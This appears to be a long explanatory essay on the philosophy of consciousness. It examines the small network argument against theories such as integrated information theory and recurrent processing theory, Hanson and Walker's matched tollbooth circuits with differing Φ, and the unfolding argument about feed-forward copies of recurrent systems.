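Aaronson and Pruss could criticize IIT by calculation because it has a formula. Most theories of consciousness don't, but a critic can still look for the smallest network that does what a theory describes. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) did this for the leading theories of the time and found that nine neurons or fewer were enough for each. It assumed that hardly anyone would call such networks conscious, and concluded that each theory was missing something.

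The neurons in these examples are idealised units whose activity depends on the units connected to them, so most of the networks could equally well be built from logic gates.

### Loops, synchrony, resonance and a thermostat

If, as recurrent processing theory holds, signals that return to an earlier stage are sufficient for consciousness, then two neurons that send signals to each other are conscious. The two bits that copy each other are wired the same way, and they also have a positive score under IIT. Other researchers have linked consciousness to neurons that fire in synchrony, which three interconnected neurons can do.

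Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory needs seven neurons. Three input neurons connect to three competing neurons, which suppress one another until only the most strongly driven one stays active (winner-take-all). The winner sends signals back to the inputs. If these signals match the inputs' current activity, the two layers keep each other active for a few hundred milliseconds, a state Grossberg calls resonance. The seventh neuron controls vigilance, which is how close the match has to be. Herzog and colleagues point out that this network is enough for learning and working memory.

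A thermostat with two neurons can serve as a test case for theories that explain perception as a loop of sensing and acting, such as the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë. The first neuron registers the temperature and drives the second, which switches the heater. The heater then changes the temperature at the first neuron, so the loop runs through the air in the room. Inside the device, the first neuron affects the second, but the second does not affect the first. The later versions of IIT therefore give the thermostat a score of zero, even though it has the loop that the sensorimotor theory describes.

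Some of these theorists had not claimed that their mechanism was sufficient for consciousness. Grossberg proposed that all conscious states are resonant but explicitly did not claim that all resonant states are conscious, and O'Regan and Noë required attention and planning as well as the loop. Herzog and colleagues mention both points and conclude only that recurrence, attention and complexity are probably necessary for consciousness, but often trivially so. For example, recurrence may be necessary only because the brain needs it for anything it does slowly. Conscious perception seems to arise only several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, and a single neuron cannot hold a signal that long, so some loop has to store it until then.

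### Nine neurons that vote

A few neurons can meet even a criterion that requires complexity. In 1998, in a forerunner of IIT, Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness depends on a functional cluster, a group of neurons that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain and that together can take on many different states. Herzog and colleagues meet both conditions with nine neurons in three clusters of three.

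The first condition is easy to meet. Tononi and Edelman's cluster index compares interactions within a group to interactions between the group and everything else, so weakening the connections between clusters can raise the index as high as one likes.

To get a large repertoire, Herzog and colleagues give each neuron 2^*p* possible states, such as different firing rates, which *p* bits can describe. The three neurons in a cluster then agree on a common state one bit at a time. They settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and the last in 200/2^*p*. Suppose *p* is 3 and the neurons start in the states 101, 001 and 110. The majority for the first bit is 1, for the second 0 and for the third 1, so after 175 milliseconds all three neurons are in state 101. For any *p*, the voting takes

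100 + 50 + … + 200/2^*p* = 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*) milliseconds,

which is always less than 200. The three neurons can therefore agree on any number of bits within a fifth of a second, and the more bits they share, the higher their complexity.

Real neurons are too slow for this, because a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond and the eighth vote has to finish in 0.8 milliseconds. The example also has the same weakness as Pruss's hard drives, because its high score comes from the number of states each part can have. In Herzog and colleagues' description, the vote on one bit has no effect on the vote on another, so treating each neuron as *p* separate bits splits each cluster into *p* unconnected groups of three bits. A defender of the complexity measure could insist on dividing parts this way. Small networks really would then have small repertoires, since nine two-state units have only 512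 joint states.

But Herzog and colleagues are also right that even very small networks can have complex dynamics, and this point doesn't depend on the voting. Three neurons, each governed by a single nonlinear equation, can settle into a fixed state, oscillate or behave chaotically. Appealing to complexity explains little until someone specifies which kind matters, how much of it is needed, and why.

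### Four criteria and thirteen theories

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made the small network argument one of four criteria for judging theories.

They begin with paradigm cases, which are so clear that any account of consciousness must get them right. They require each case to have a conscious and an unconscious version. In a masking experiment, for instance, an experimenter briefly flashes an arrow and then a second shape that can hide it. With some delays between the two, people see the arrow in about half the trials. Even an unseen arrow can speed up their response to the second shape if both point the same way. A theory should explain what differs between the trials in which people see the arrow and those in which they don't.

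A theory must also address the unfolding argument, which concerns feed-forward networks that behave exactly like recurrent ones, and the small network argument, along with its counterpart for large networks. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory has to explain which of them has the single experience we seem to have. Finally, to address the other systems argument, a theory must specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

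Doerig and colleagues applied these criteria to thirteen theories.

| Theory | What it links to consciousness | Main challenges, according to Doerig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | Synchronised groups of neurons that bind features into one percept | Paradigm cases |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | Quantum events in microtubules, which are structures inside neurons | Paradigm cases |
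| Integrated information theory | Φ above zero | Unfolding; small and large networks |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals returning to earlier stages | Unfolding; small and large networks |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting to many processes | Small and large networks |
| Adaptive resonance theory | A match between expectation and input | Small and large networks; unfolding on some readings |
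| Higher-order thought theory | Representing one's own mental state | Small networks or other systems, depending on the reading |
| Predictive processing | Predictions of sensory input | Small networks or other systems, depending on the reading |
| Thalamocortical loops | Rhythmic activity between thalamus and cortex | Other systems |
| NMDA theory | A particular type of synapse | Other systems |
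| Attention schema theory | A model of one's own attention | Other systems; small networks if the model can be simple |
| Sensorimotor theory | Mastery of how sensation changes with action | Other systems; small networks if any loop counts |
| Self comes to mind | Interaction between representations of the self and of objects | Other systems |

Every theory faces at least one challenge, but Doerig and colleagues do not recommend discarding any of them on that basis. They observe that when a theory describes its mechanism precisely, someone can build the mechanism from a few neurons. A vague description prevents this, but it also leaves no way to tell whether an octopus or a computer has the mechanism. They suspect that many theories stay vague partly for this reason.

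In their case against IIT, they mistakenly say that a system never has a lower Φ than its parts, and that because gravity connects everything, IIT might imply that only the universe as a whole is conscious. In one counterexample, two bits copy each other and a third bit copies one of them. The pair has a positive Φ, but the three together have a Φ of zero under one-directional cuts because the third bit affects nothing.

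Fahrenfort and van Gaal (2020), in *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power*, object that most of the criteria are not neutral between theories. They say the criteria depend on whether two systems are functionally equivalent, whereas empirical theories are about mechanisms. This is a serious objection to the unfolding argument but less of a threat to the small network argument, because two neurons in a loop are supposed to contain the mechanism itself, not to be functionally equivalent to a brain.

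### A miniature global workspace

Doerig and colleagues also describe a tiny global workspace, in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small group of central neurons with loops among them. On the simplest reading of global workspace theory, the peripheral neurons compete, the winner's signal enters the central group, and the central neurons broadcast it to the whole network, which makes the information conscious. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system and the vegetative nervous system, which regulates functions like heartbeat and digestion, arguably also broadcast information, though supporters of the theory do not consider them conscious.

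Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed the theory, describe a much richer workspace. They write that people can report any information that reaches it, keep it in memory, connect it with other ideas and apply it to any problem they like. They think the workspace evolved for this flexible sharing, which a network with two peripheral neurons clearly cannot do. Albantakis notes that when Dehaene and his colleagues published a simple neural model of a workspace in 1998, they already warned that it was not an exhaustive description of a conscious one. Naccache (2020), in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories*, a reply to Doerig and colleagues, maintains that the theory can answer the small network argument.

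The miniature arguably leaves out much of what the theory's developers had in mind. But if the theory requires flexible sharing, its developers have to specify how flexible the sharing must be and how many processes must receive the information. This matters in practice because programmers have already written small programs with a workspace.

### Adding an ingredient

Herzog and colleagues argue that requiring attention for consciousness doesn't rule out tiny networks, because a single extra input from a second small group of neurons can add attention to a network. O'Regan and Noë propose this requirement. In their example, people drive mostly on autopilot, but they consciously perceive a traffic sign when they have to plan their route and so pay attention to it. Requiring cognition in general doesn't solve the problem either, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding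 the square root of 2 and presumably isn't conscious.

Herzog and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that attention and cognition can occur in people without consciousness. That evidence shows only that neither is sufficient by itself, and a theorist could still hold that attention and recurrence are sufficient together. But a network with both can still be very small, because each ingredient defined as a simple computation requires only a few more neurons. Doerig and colleagues also worry that if the added ingredient is what rules out the small network, it may explain more about consciousness than the theory's original mechanism.

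A theory can still exclude small networks by requiring something that a few neurons can't supply. Michel and Lau defend higher-order theories this way in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. Doerig and colleagues had argued that if a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, then any two-stage computer program is conscious. Michel and Lau reply that in the philosopher David Rosenthal's version of the theory, the second stage must be able to represent things with concepts, and they doubt that small networks have concepts.

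Michel and Lau's own preferred version, perceptual reality monitoring, gives the higher-order mechanism three tasks. It must distinguish activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain produces itself, as in imagination, and it must distinguish meaningful signals from noise. It must also send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They consider this last task the most important.

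The last requirement is reasonable, because there is little point in monitoring what is real if nothing in the system uses the result. However, all three tasks come in degrees. One neuron could fire only when a signal inside the network coincides with activity in a sensor, and could then influence a choice between two actions. Michel and Lau would rightly say that this isn't general reasoning. But that would then be the main reason for excluding the network, and they do not say how general the reasoning has to be.

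### Setting a minimum size

Another option is to say that consciousness needs more neurons. Herzog and colleagues reply by describing a row of 10¹⁰ neurons, about a tenth as many as in a human brain, in which each neuron connects only to its left and right neighbours. A row of three neurons has the same kind of wiring, and they see no obvious reason why the long row should be better able to produce consciousness. Doerig and colleagues give a simpler example, in which millions of neurons all do the same thing and so behave like one neuron.

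These examples show that size alone isn't enough, but it might still matter with the right wiring and update rule. In Mayeux's ring of XOR units, each unit takes input only from itself and two neighbours, yet under version 4.0 of IIT the guaranteed minimum of Φ rises enormously as the ring gets longer. Someone who accepts IIT therefore has a reason to treat some long, simply wired networks differently from short ones, but the number of units matters only because of the theory's account of integration.

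In a 2007 commentary, John Taylor, whose own model was among those that Herzog and colleagues criticised, found their criterion interesting and its result disturbing. He took the criterion to cast suspicion on any model that works with "of the order of 10–100 or so" neurons, as quoted in the blog post *The Small Network Argument* (2009). According to Doerig and colleagues, he held that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. His range is more demanding than the original examples, which had at most nine neurons. It also covers more elaborate models, such as a hierarchy of resonating networks, which Doerig and colleagues think would need fewer than 100 neurons.

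Any particular minimum number of neurons seems hard to justify. Albantakis holds that either it feels like something to be a given system or it does not. If she is right and the minimum is 100 neurons, adding the hundredth neuron would make a network conscious even though it was doing almost the same thing with 99. A theorist could avoid this by saying that consciousness fades gradually as networks get smaller, but then very small networks may have a little of it, and there is no minimum.

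Evidence from animals doesn't establish a minimum size either. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that the nematode worm *C. elegans* can learn to avoid things with only 302 neurons. A bee has about a million. Birch doesn't rule out that the worm is conscious, but thinks it would be credulous to infer this from its avoidance learning alone. Without agreement on whether worms or bees are conscious, anyone who sets a minimum size relies on the same intuition about small systems that the minimum was supposed to support. Albantakis's charge that such thresholds are arbitrary seems right when the threshold is only a number.

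Her charge does not apply to a minimum that follows from the theory itself, even a very small one. If a theory required a conscious system to distinguish a thousand situations, a network of two-state units would need at least ten units, because nine have only 512 states.

### Accepting minimal consciousness

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, accepts that small recurrent networks have some kind of consciousness, however slight. IIT's developers say the same about systems that meet their conditions. Albantakis thinks any principled theory will have this implication.

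Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two three-neuron networks that are each conscious. The result might be one consciousness, still two, or several new ones in different combinations of neurons. If every loop is conscious, the number of consciousnesses quickly becomes unmanageable as neurons are added. Ten neurons that all connect to one another contain 45 pairs, each of which is a loop, and 1,013 different groups of two or more.

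IIT settles such cases by requiring a conscious system to outscore every system that overlaps it. If the link between the two networks runs in only one direction, the six neurons together score zero and the networks remain separate. With strong enough links in both directions, the whole could outscore all its parts, and one consciousness would then replace the two. Doerig and colleagues consider IIT's criterion partly arbitrary, because other measures also satisfy the theory's axioms and give different results, but recurrent processing theory, as they describe it, has no comparable rule.

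Lamme's evidence also does not show that any loop is conscious. His case rests on findings that signals returning to earlier visual areas are needed for grouping the parts of a scene, a function he links to conscious experience. These findings support only a connection between consciousness and recurrence that organises a scene in a visual system, and two neurons in a loop have no scene to organise.

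Doerig and colleagues object that we cannot use data to determine which small networks are conscious, because none of them is a paradigm case. But for the same reason, we have no data showing that they are unconscious. This is a problem for the 2007 argument, which relied on readers' reluctance to attribute consciousness to a few neurons. The 2020 version is better because it requires theorists either to say what the network lacks or to accept that it is conscious and explain which other systems are conscious and why.

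The 2020 version still cannot avoid philosophy, which Doerig and colleagues had hoped to leave aside. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021), another reply to them, argues that collecting any data on consciousness already requires a stance on the hard problem, the question of why physical processes are accompanied by experience. This is hard to deny for two neurons, which cannot report anything, even if one disputes it for experiments on people.

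### Limiting the theory to human brains

A theorist can also limit the theory to healthy adults who can report their experiences, which puts toy networks outside its scope. Birch calls this the cautious interpretation of global workspace theory and contrasts it with an ambitious one.

The drawback is that the theory cannot answer the other systems argument. Doerig and colleagues give the example of a person with a greatly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life and is as conscious as anyone else. Explanations based on ordinary brain anatomy don't easily apply to this person. If a theorist replies that some other part of the brain has taken over the missing functions, then those functions are what matter, and other systems might have them too. Doerig and colleagues compare this to Microsoft Word, which runs on different operating systems. Describing the Windows version in detail doesn't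 explain what Word is or which other machines could run it.

On the ambitious interpretation, global broadcasting makes information conscious wherever it occurs. Birch asks how much of the human network could then be removed. A person might lose the ability to speak, and then the ability to think about other people's minds, and it is unclear when the remaining broadcast would stop being enough. If any broadcast is enough, very simple robots are conscious, whereas requiring the full human set of receiving systems would rule out every other animal. To find out which parts are dispensable, we would already need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what we wanted the theory to tell us.

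Birch calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence that a healthy human brain with an intact workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but that condition is so demanding that no other animal meets it. A less demanding condition applies to more systems but has weaker evidence. For example, the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, which many animals have. Merker relies heavily on evidence from children born with severe damage to the cortex, who seem to recognise people and respond to them emotionally but cannot report any experience.

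Birch's dilemma concerns animals such as bees and crabs, but it also applies to toy networks. Requiring only a two-neuron loop is about as undemanding as a condition can be, and no evidence from humans shows that such a loop is sufficient for consciousness. Requiring everything an adult human brain does would exclude the loop, but it would also exclude bees. The small network argument counts against undemanding conditions and the other systems argument counts against demanding ones, so it isn't surprising that most of the thirteen theories have trouble with at least one of these arguments.

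Michel and Lau suggest that the gap may be smaller than it looks. They accept that a machine with the right mechanism could in principle be conscious. But the mechanism would have to work in real time alongside a full perceptual and reasoning system, and they think it possible that only hardware very similar to a living brain could do this. If so, a general theory might apply to few systems besides brains, even if nobody adds that restriction. This is a prediction about engineering, though, and they say they do not insist on it.

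Birch proposes assuming only that conscious perception helps with a certain group of cognitive abilities, then looking for those abilities in animals and testing whether masking disrupts them. Researchers could try this with bees, but not with a two-neuron loop, which has none of those abilities.

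## Two tollbooth circuits with the same states and different scores

Arguments about tiny networks often stall on whether a few neurons could be conscious. Comparing matched pairs of machines avoids that question. In most published pairs, though, the machines match only in their inputs and outputs, and the feed-forward one needs far more parts. A defender of IIT can suggest that Φ reflects a real advantage of the recurrent machine, such as needing fewer parts. Hanson and Walker (2019) tried to rule out this explanation in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. They looked for pairs with the same number of parts and states, in which each state of one machine corresponds to exactly one state of the other and the two always change state in step.

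### Two ways to count to four

A two-bit counter (a made-up example, not one from Hanson and Walker) shows how such a pair is possible. The counter cycles through four states, and its builder can choose which bit pattern stands for which count.

| Count | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary binary, the low bit (on the right) flips at every step, regardless of the high bit. The high bit's next value is the XOR of the two bits. Influence between them therefore runs only from the low bit to the high bit, so the pair scores zero under the one-directional cuts of versions 3.0 and 4.0.

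Gray code is an ordering in which only one bit changes at each step. If *a* is the left bit and *b* the right, the rule is *a*′ = *b* and *b*′ = not *a*. Each bit now depends entirely on the other, as with the two bits that copy each other, so the pair scores above zero. Tononi's 2004 formula also distinguishes the two counters, though less sharply, giving 1 bit to the binary counter and 2 bits to the Gray counter.

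If both counters start at 00, their counts always match, and anyone with the table can work out one counter's state from the other's.

The binary counter's score of zero applies to its two bits together. The low bit determines its own next value, and some versions of IIT can give a single unit with such a self-loop a score above zero. Under those versions, the binary counter might contain one minimally conscious bit, but the two bits would still not form a conscious whole.

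### Building the tollbooth

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, applied the same idea to the controller of a tollbooth. The barrier lifts when the booth has received eight quarters, or $2. The controller must count the coins, so it needs eight states, which they call A to H. Three bits have exactly eight patterns, one for each state, so a three-bit circuit can serve as the controller.

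Hanson and Walker designed two such circuits. They assigned bit patterns to the states at random in one, and in the other chose the patterns so that influence would run one way. In both, state A is 000, because they assume that the motor lifts the barrier when it receives that pattern.

| State | Coins counted | Circuit with feedback | One-way circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (barrier lifts) | 000 | 000 |
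| B | 1 | 110 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 010 | 010 |
| D | 3 | 101 | 110 |
| E | 4 | 111 | 001 |
| F | 5 | 011 | 101 |
| G | 6 | 001 | 011 |
| H | 7 | 100 | 111 |

The table determines whether each bit changes at each coin. In the circuit with feedback, for instance, the first coin takes 000 to 110, so bits 1 and 2 must change from 0 to 1 while bit 3 stays at 0.

Hanson and Walker store each bit in a JK flip-flop, a standard electronic component with two inputs, J and K. At each tick of a clock, the flip-flop keeps its bit if both inputs are 0, sets it to 1 if only J is 1, resets it to 0 if only K is 1, and flips it if both are 1. For any change a designer wants, two of the four input combinations work. For example, a bit at 0 that should become 1 needs J to be 1, but K can be either, since setting and flipping both turn a 0 into a 1.

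Hanson and Walker use this freedom to keep the logic simple, with the help of Karnaugh maps. These are truth tables laid out in Gray-code order, so that neighbouring entries differ in only one bit, which makes it easy to spot a bit that makes no difference. For example, the K input of bit 2 in the circuit with feedback matters only in the four states where bit 2 is 1. It has to be 1 in 010 and 011, and 0 in 110 and 111. Bit 3 makes no difference, so K is the opposite of bit 1, and a single NOT gate can supply it. Working through all six inputs in this way gives the following rules.

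| | Circuit with feedback | One-way circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | J is 1 unless bits 2 and 3 are both 1; K is 1 unless bit 2 is 0 and bit 3 is 1 | Flips at every coin |
| Bit 2 | J is 1 if bits 1 and 3 are equal; K is 1 if bit 1 is 0 | Flips if bit 1 is 1 |
| Bit 3 | J is 1 if bit 1 is 0 and bit 2 is 1; K is 1 if bits 1 and 2 are both 0 | Flips if bits 1 and 2 are both 1 |

In the circuit with feedback, every bit depends on both of the others. Hanson and Walker ran it through PyPhi and found a Φ above zero in all eight states. In the one-way circuit, no bit depends on a later one, and Φ is zero in all eight states. Both circuits have three flip-flops, but the one-way circuit needs less logic between them.

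### Finding the one-way labels

To find labels that make influence run one way, Hanson and Walker divide the eight states into two equal blocks such that the present block always determines the next one. The even counts {A, C, E, G} and the odd counts {B, D, F, H} have this property, because each coin moves the circuit from one block to the other. Bit 1 records the block and can be updated without information from the other bits, since it only has to alternate.

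They then halve each block. A and E go together, as do B and F, C and G, and D and H. Each coin leads from one of these pairs to a definite next pair, so bit 2 can record which half of its block the state is in, using only bit 1 and its own value. A last halving separates the two members of each pair, and bit 3 records the result. (Hanson and Walker call this a nested sequence of preserved partitions, but these partitions divide the machine's states, whereas IIT's partitions divide its parts.)

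The labels they arrive at are ordinary binary numbers written backwards, with the lowest digit first. Each bit flips when all the lower digits are 1, which is how one carries when adding 1 by hand. So the supposedly unconscious tollbooth is the binary counter from any electronics textbook. (The paper's methods section states a different rule for bit 3, identical to one in the 2019 paper, but only the rule in the table above produces the listed states.)

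The 2019 paper has two smaller demonstrations without a tollbooth. One machine consists of an AND gate and an OR gate that each take both gates as inputs. Its states 00, 01 and 11 never change, and 10 leads to 01. In its twin, the first bit copies itself and the second takes the OR of both. The states 00, 01 and 11 again never change, but 10 leads to 11. If we match 01 in each machine with 11 in the other, the two behave identically. Yet Φ is positive for the AND/OR machine and zero for its twin.

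The other demonstration starts from a machine made of two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs are equal, and one XOR gate. This machine has a positive Φ in every state for which Φ is defined. Its twin consists of a bit that flips at every step, a bit that never changes, and a bit that copies the unchanging one. The flipping bit has no connection to the other two, so the twin looks like two separate devices.

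### A toll of seven quarters

The method doesn't work for every machine. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that it requires a lot of symmetry among the states, and that there seems to be no way to tell in advance whether a machine has enough. They add that some eight-state machines need everything a three-bit circuit can do and cannot run on three bits without feedback.

A small change to the toll shows this. Suppose the barrier lifted after seven quarters. The first bit of a one-way circuit depends only on itself, so once the booth is cycling, the bit either alternates or stays the same. It can't alternate, because seven is odd and the bit would have the wrong value when the cycle restarted. If it stays the same, the other two bits can form only four patterns, which is too few for seven states. Therefore, no one-way circuit of three bits can run this booth.

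Adding bits to the end of a one-way chain doesn't solve the problem. Each new bit either leaves the cycle length unchanged or doubles it, so the number of steps before the chain repeats is always a power of two. This limits a broader claim in the 2019 paper, where Hanson and Walker cite the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result about breaking automata into simpler ones, to argue that every system with a positive Φ has a feed-forward equivalent, usually a larger one. But the theorem allows building blocks with more than two states, and the seven-quarter booth needs one with seven. Building that block from bits would require feedback inside it.

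A critic could still imitate the seven-quarter booth's outputs with a long binary counter that counts every coin and a few gates that recognise multiples of seven. With forty bits, it would work for about a trillion coins before it overflowed. But it would have about a trillion states where the booth has seven, so the two would match only in input and output. A closer match, state by state and part for part, is possible for a toll of eight quarters but not for a toll of seven. The eight-quarter case is enough for Hanson and Walker, who need only one matched pair to show that Φ doesn't measure efficiency.

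### What the authors conclude

Hanson and Walker conclude that the circuits differ only in how they encode the same eight states. They compare the two encodings to one sentence in two languages. On their view, a state gets its meaning from its place in the cycle, such as coming after two coins and before four, and the pattern of voltages that represents it is arbitrary. They see no reason why there should be experience in one circuit but not the other as the coins go in. They therefore propose that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for any two machines whose states correspond in this way. The 2020 paper connects this requirement with a general argument about falsification, which Kleiner and Hoel develop at length in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021).

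Hanson and Walker also give group complexity, a quantity from automata theory, as an example of a measure that meets their requirement. To calculate it, one first converts a machine to one-way form and then measures how complicated the result is, so the original wiring doesn't affect the score. They think it is much too simple to capture experience. It is useful here mainly because it shows how strict the requirement is. Any theory that meets it must give the same score to every machine that cycles through eight states, however the machine is built.

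They suggest that their view could explain why all human brains can be conscious even though no two are wired in quite the same way, since different brains would be different implementations of one kind of computation. This is weak evidence for their view, because IIT explains the same fact equally well. All healthy human brains are full of feedback, and IIT doesn't require them to match connection by connection.

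### Same dynamics, different causes

IIT's developers had found the same thing a few weeks before the 2019 paper came out. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) examined all 5,040 three-bit machines that pass through all eight states before repeating. These are exactly the possible tollbooth controllers, because once A is assigned 000, the other seven patterns can be assigned in 5,040 ways.

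The 5,040 machines are identical in how their whole states follow one another. Each is perfectly predictable, with 3 bits of information about the next state. But Albantakis and Tononi devised a simplified version of Φ for the comparison, and by that measure some machines are highly integrated while others score zero.

Influence runs one way throughout in only 96 of the 5,040 machines. In such a machine, one bit has to alternate, a second can respond to it in 2 ways that produce the full cycle, and the third can respond to the other two in 8 ways. The three bits can take these roles in 6 orders, which gives 2 × 8 × 6 = 96. Random labels, as in Hanson and Walker's first circuit, therefore have about a 2 percent chance of producing one of these machines.

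Albantakis and Tononi explain the differences by causal composition, their term for which groups of parts constrain which others. They compare two of the machines in the state 011. In one, each pair of bits fixes the next value of a different bit, so together the pairs correctly specify all three. In the other, groups within the machine correctly specify the next values of only two individual bits. An outside observer who knows the whole state can work out the remaining value. But Albantakis and Tononi hold that information exists for the machine itself only if some mechanism inside it makes it explicit, and no mechanism in the second machine does this for the remaining value.

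They also compared machines with their time-reversals. A tollbooth that ran backwards would pass through the same states in the opposite order. More than half of all three-bit machines with reversible dynamics differ from their reversals in integration, in the total information their parts specify, or in both. Most logic gates can't run backwards, because several inputs give the same output, so producing the reversed sequence generally requires different gates.

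*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents three more machines of this kind, each made of three two-state units. They have the same input–output behaviour and go through the same sequence of eight global states, but their causal structures differ, so under the theory they have different experiences. Albantakis later summarised this view as saying that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than its behaviour.

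This reply succeeds if Hanson and Walker meant that Φ responds to nothing real, because the circuits have different wires and respond differently to interference. Forcing bit 3 to the wrong value leaves bits 1 and 2 unaffected in the one-way tollbooth, but in the circuit with feedback the error can spread to both. Hanson and Walker recognise that one can define the relevant differences by the implementation, but they object that only IIT's own starting assumptions support this choice. IIT's developers defend it with the argument from the unity of experience, which the tollbooths neither strengthen nor weaken.

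### Replacing a machine that something else depends on

Relabelling is harmless in the tollbooth partly because so little depends on the labels. The motor responds only to 000, and the circuit's only input is the signal that another coin has dropped. Suppose the booth also had a display, wired for the circuit with feedback, that showed how many quarters the driver had paid. If an engineer swapped in the one-way circuit, a driver who had paid three quarters would see a 1, because the pattern 110 means three coins in the one-way circuit and one coin in the circuit with feedback.

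Albantakis and Tononi make the same point with a three-bit agent connected to a one-bit environment. When they replace the agent with another whose own dynamics are equivalent, the combined system behaves differently unless they also change how the environment works. They add that an organism has little control over how its environment works, so some implementations will generally serve it better than others. This only partly answers Hanson and Walker's claim that evolution could not favour a high Φ as such, because the implementation that suits a given environment may not be the one with more feedback.

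An engineer could also fix the display by adding a translator that converts the one-way circuit's patterns into the old ones. The translator needs no feedback, so the enlarged circuit still scores zero as a whole. But it has more parts than the original and no longer matches it part for part. Hanson and Walker's strict equivalence is therefore most convincing for machines that, unlike brains, are nearly cut off from their surroundings.

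### What an encoding is in a physical circuit

Some changes of label affect only the description of a device. For example, an engineer can call a high voltage 0 instead of 1, or number the flip-flops in a different order. Three bits allow 48 such changes, and none of them alters the wiring or the value of Φ.

No change of that sort turns one tollbooth into the other. The engineer would have to disconnect bits 2 and 3 from bit 1 and replace most of the gates. The voltages would also differ afterwards. If 1 is the high voltage, the first coin leaves two flip-flops high in the circuit with feedback and only one in the one-way circuit. Hanson and Walker's statement that the machines differ by a permutation of labels is true of their state diagrams, but it is misleading as a description of the hardware, because an encoding in this sense is a fact about the circuit that anyone can check with a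 voltmeter.

A defender of Hanson and Walker could answer that a voltmeter gives this result only if we have decided that the flip-flops are the parts. In the circuit with feedback, we can define a "virtual bit" that is 0 in states A, C, E and G and 1 in the others. This bit flips with every coin, like bit 1 of the one-way circuit. Two more virtual bits can stand for the one-way circuit's other two bits. In terms of these virtual bits, the circuit with feedback is also a one-way counter.

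The best reason to prefer the flip-flops is that we can change them one at a time. To change the first virtual bit without changing the other two, an experimenter must alter two flip-flops in state A, all three in state C, and only one in state E. IIT defines causal power by what happens when someone sets one part and leaves the rest alone, so the virtual bits are poor candidates for parts in that sense.

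The same reasoning makes it hard to treat flip-flops as the smallest parts. Hanson and Walker say that Φ is the same whether the builder uses AND, OR and NOT gates or only NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. That is true as long as only the flip-flops count as parts. But an experimenter can interfere with single gates too, and an electronic flip-flop typically holds its bit in gates that feed back into each other, so the one-way tollbooth has a small loop inside each of its three flip-flops. If IIT counted gates as parts, it might find several very small conscious systems there instead of none. The two tollbooths would probably still get different verdicts, but a diagram that shows only three bits would not be enough to establish that the one-way circuit's Φ is zero.

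## Recurrent networks and feed-forward copies that behave alike

The tollbooth circuits match state for state, but few machines have a feed-forward copy that close. Every recurrent machine does have a feed-forward copy that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, as long as the copy can be much larger and only has to work for a limited time. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this fact to argue against what they call causal structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. They mainly target IIT and recurrent processing theory.

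### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, and ultimately on what people report.
2. For every recurrent system, some feed-forward system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment based on physical measurements can distinguish two such systems, unless it measures their internal workings.
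4. Researchers cannot treat any pattern of brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are still trying to find out how brain activity and consciousness are related.

Supporters of a theory that says consciousness requires recurrence must reject the theory if they accept that a feed-forward copy of a conscious system is also conscious. If they deny that the copy is conscious, no experiment can support them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science. Inspecting the copy would show that it has no loops, but this is evidence that it is unconscious only for someone who already believes the theory.

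Doerig and colleagues argue that experiments that interfere with the brain don't change this, because a magnetic pulse or a current from an electrode is just another input. The feed-forward copy then has to respond correctly to those inputs too.

In one example from Doerig and colleagues, a surgeon replaces the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve impulses as the original tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before, and she says that she still enjoys the sound of rain. If the implant exchanges signals with the rest of the brain in both directions, though, its parts still lie on loops that run through other areas, so IIT does not automatically exclude them. IIT does predict that her experience changes, because the implant has a different causal structure from the tissue it replaced. Doerig and colleagues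 recognise that the hearing areas may not be separable from the rest of the brain, and say that one can unfold the whole brain instead.

### Parity with and without a loop

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A recurrent circuit can compute it with one XOR gate and one memory bit that starts at 0. The gate takes the XOR of each new bit and the memory bit, which then stores the result. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory bit becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1. The circuit works for a string of any length. If we count the gate and the memory bit as two units, each gets its next value from the other, so they have a Φ above zero, like the two bits that copy each other.

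A feed-forward circuit for eight bits needs seven XOR gates, because each gate can merge only two signals. If the bits arrive one at a time, the gates can form a chain. The front cell copies the newest bit, and each gate behind it takes the XOR of the newest bit and the previous output of the element in front of it. The front cell then holds the latest bit, the gate behind it holds the parity of the latest two, and the gate at the end holds the parity of the latest eight. If everything starts at 0, the output of the last gate matches the memory bit at every step for eight steps. No element affects an earlier one, so the chain as a whole has a Φ of zero.

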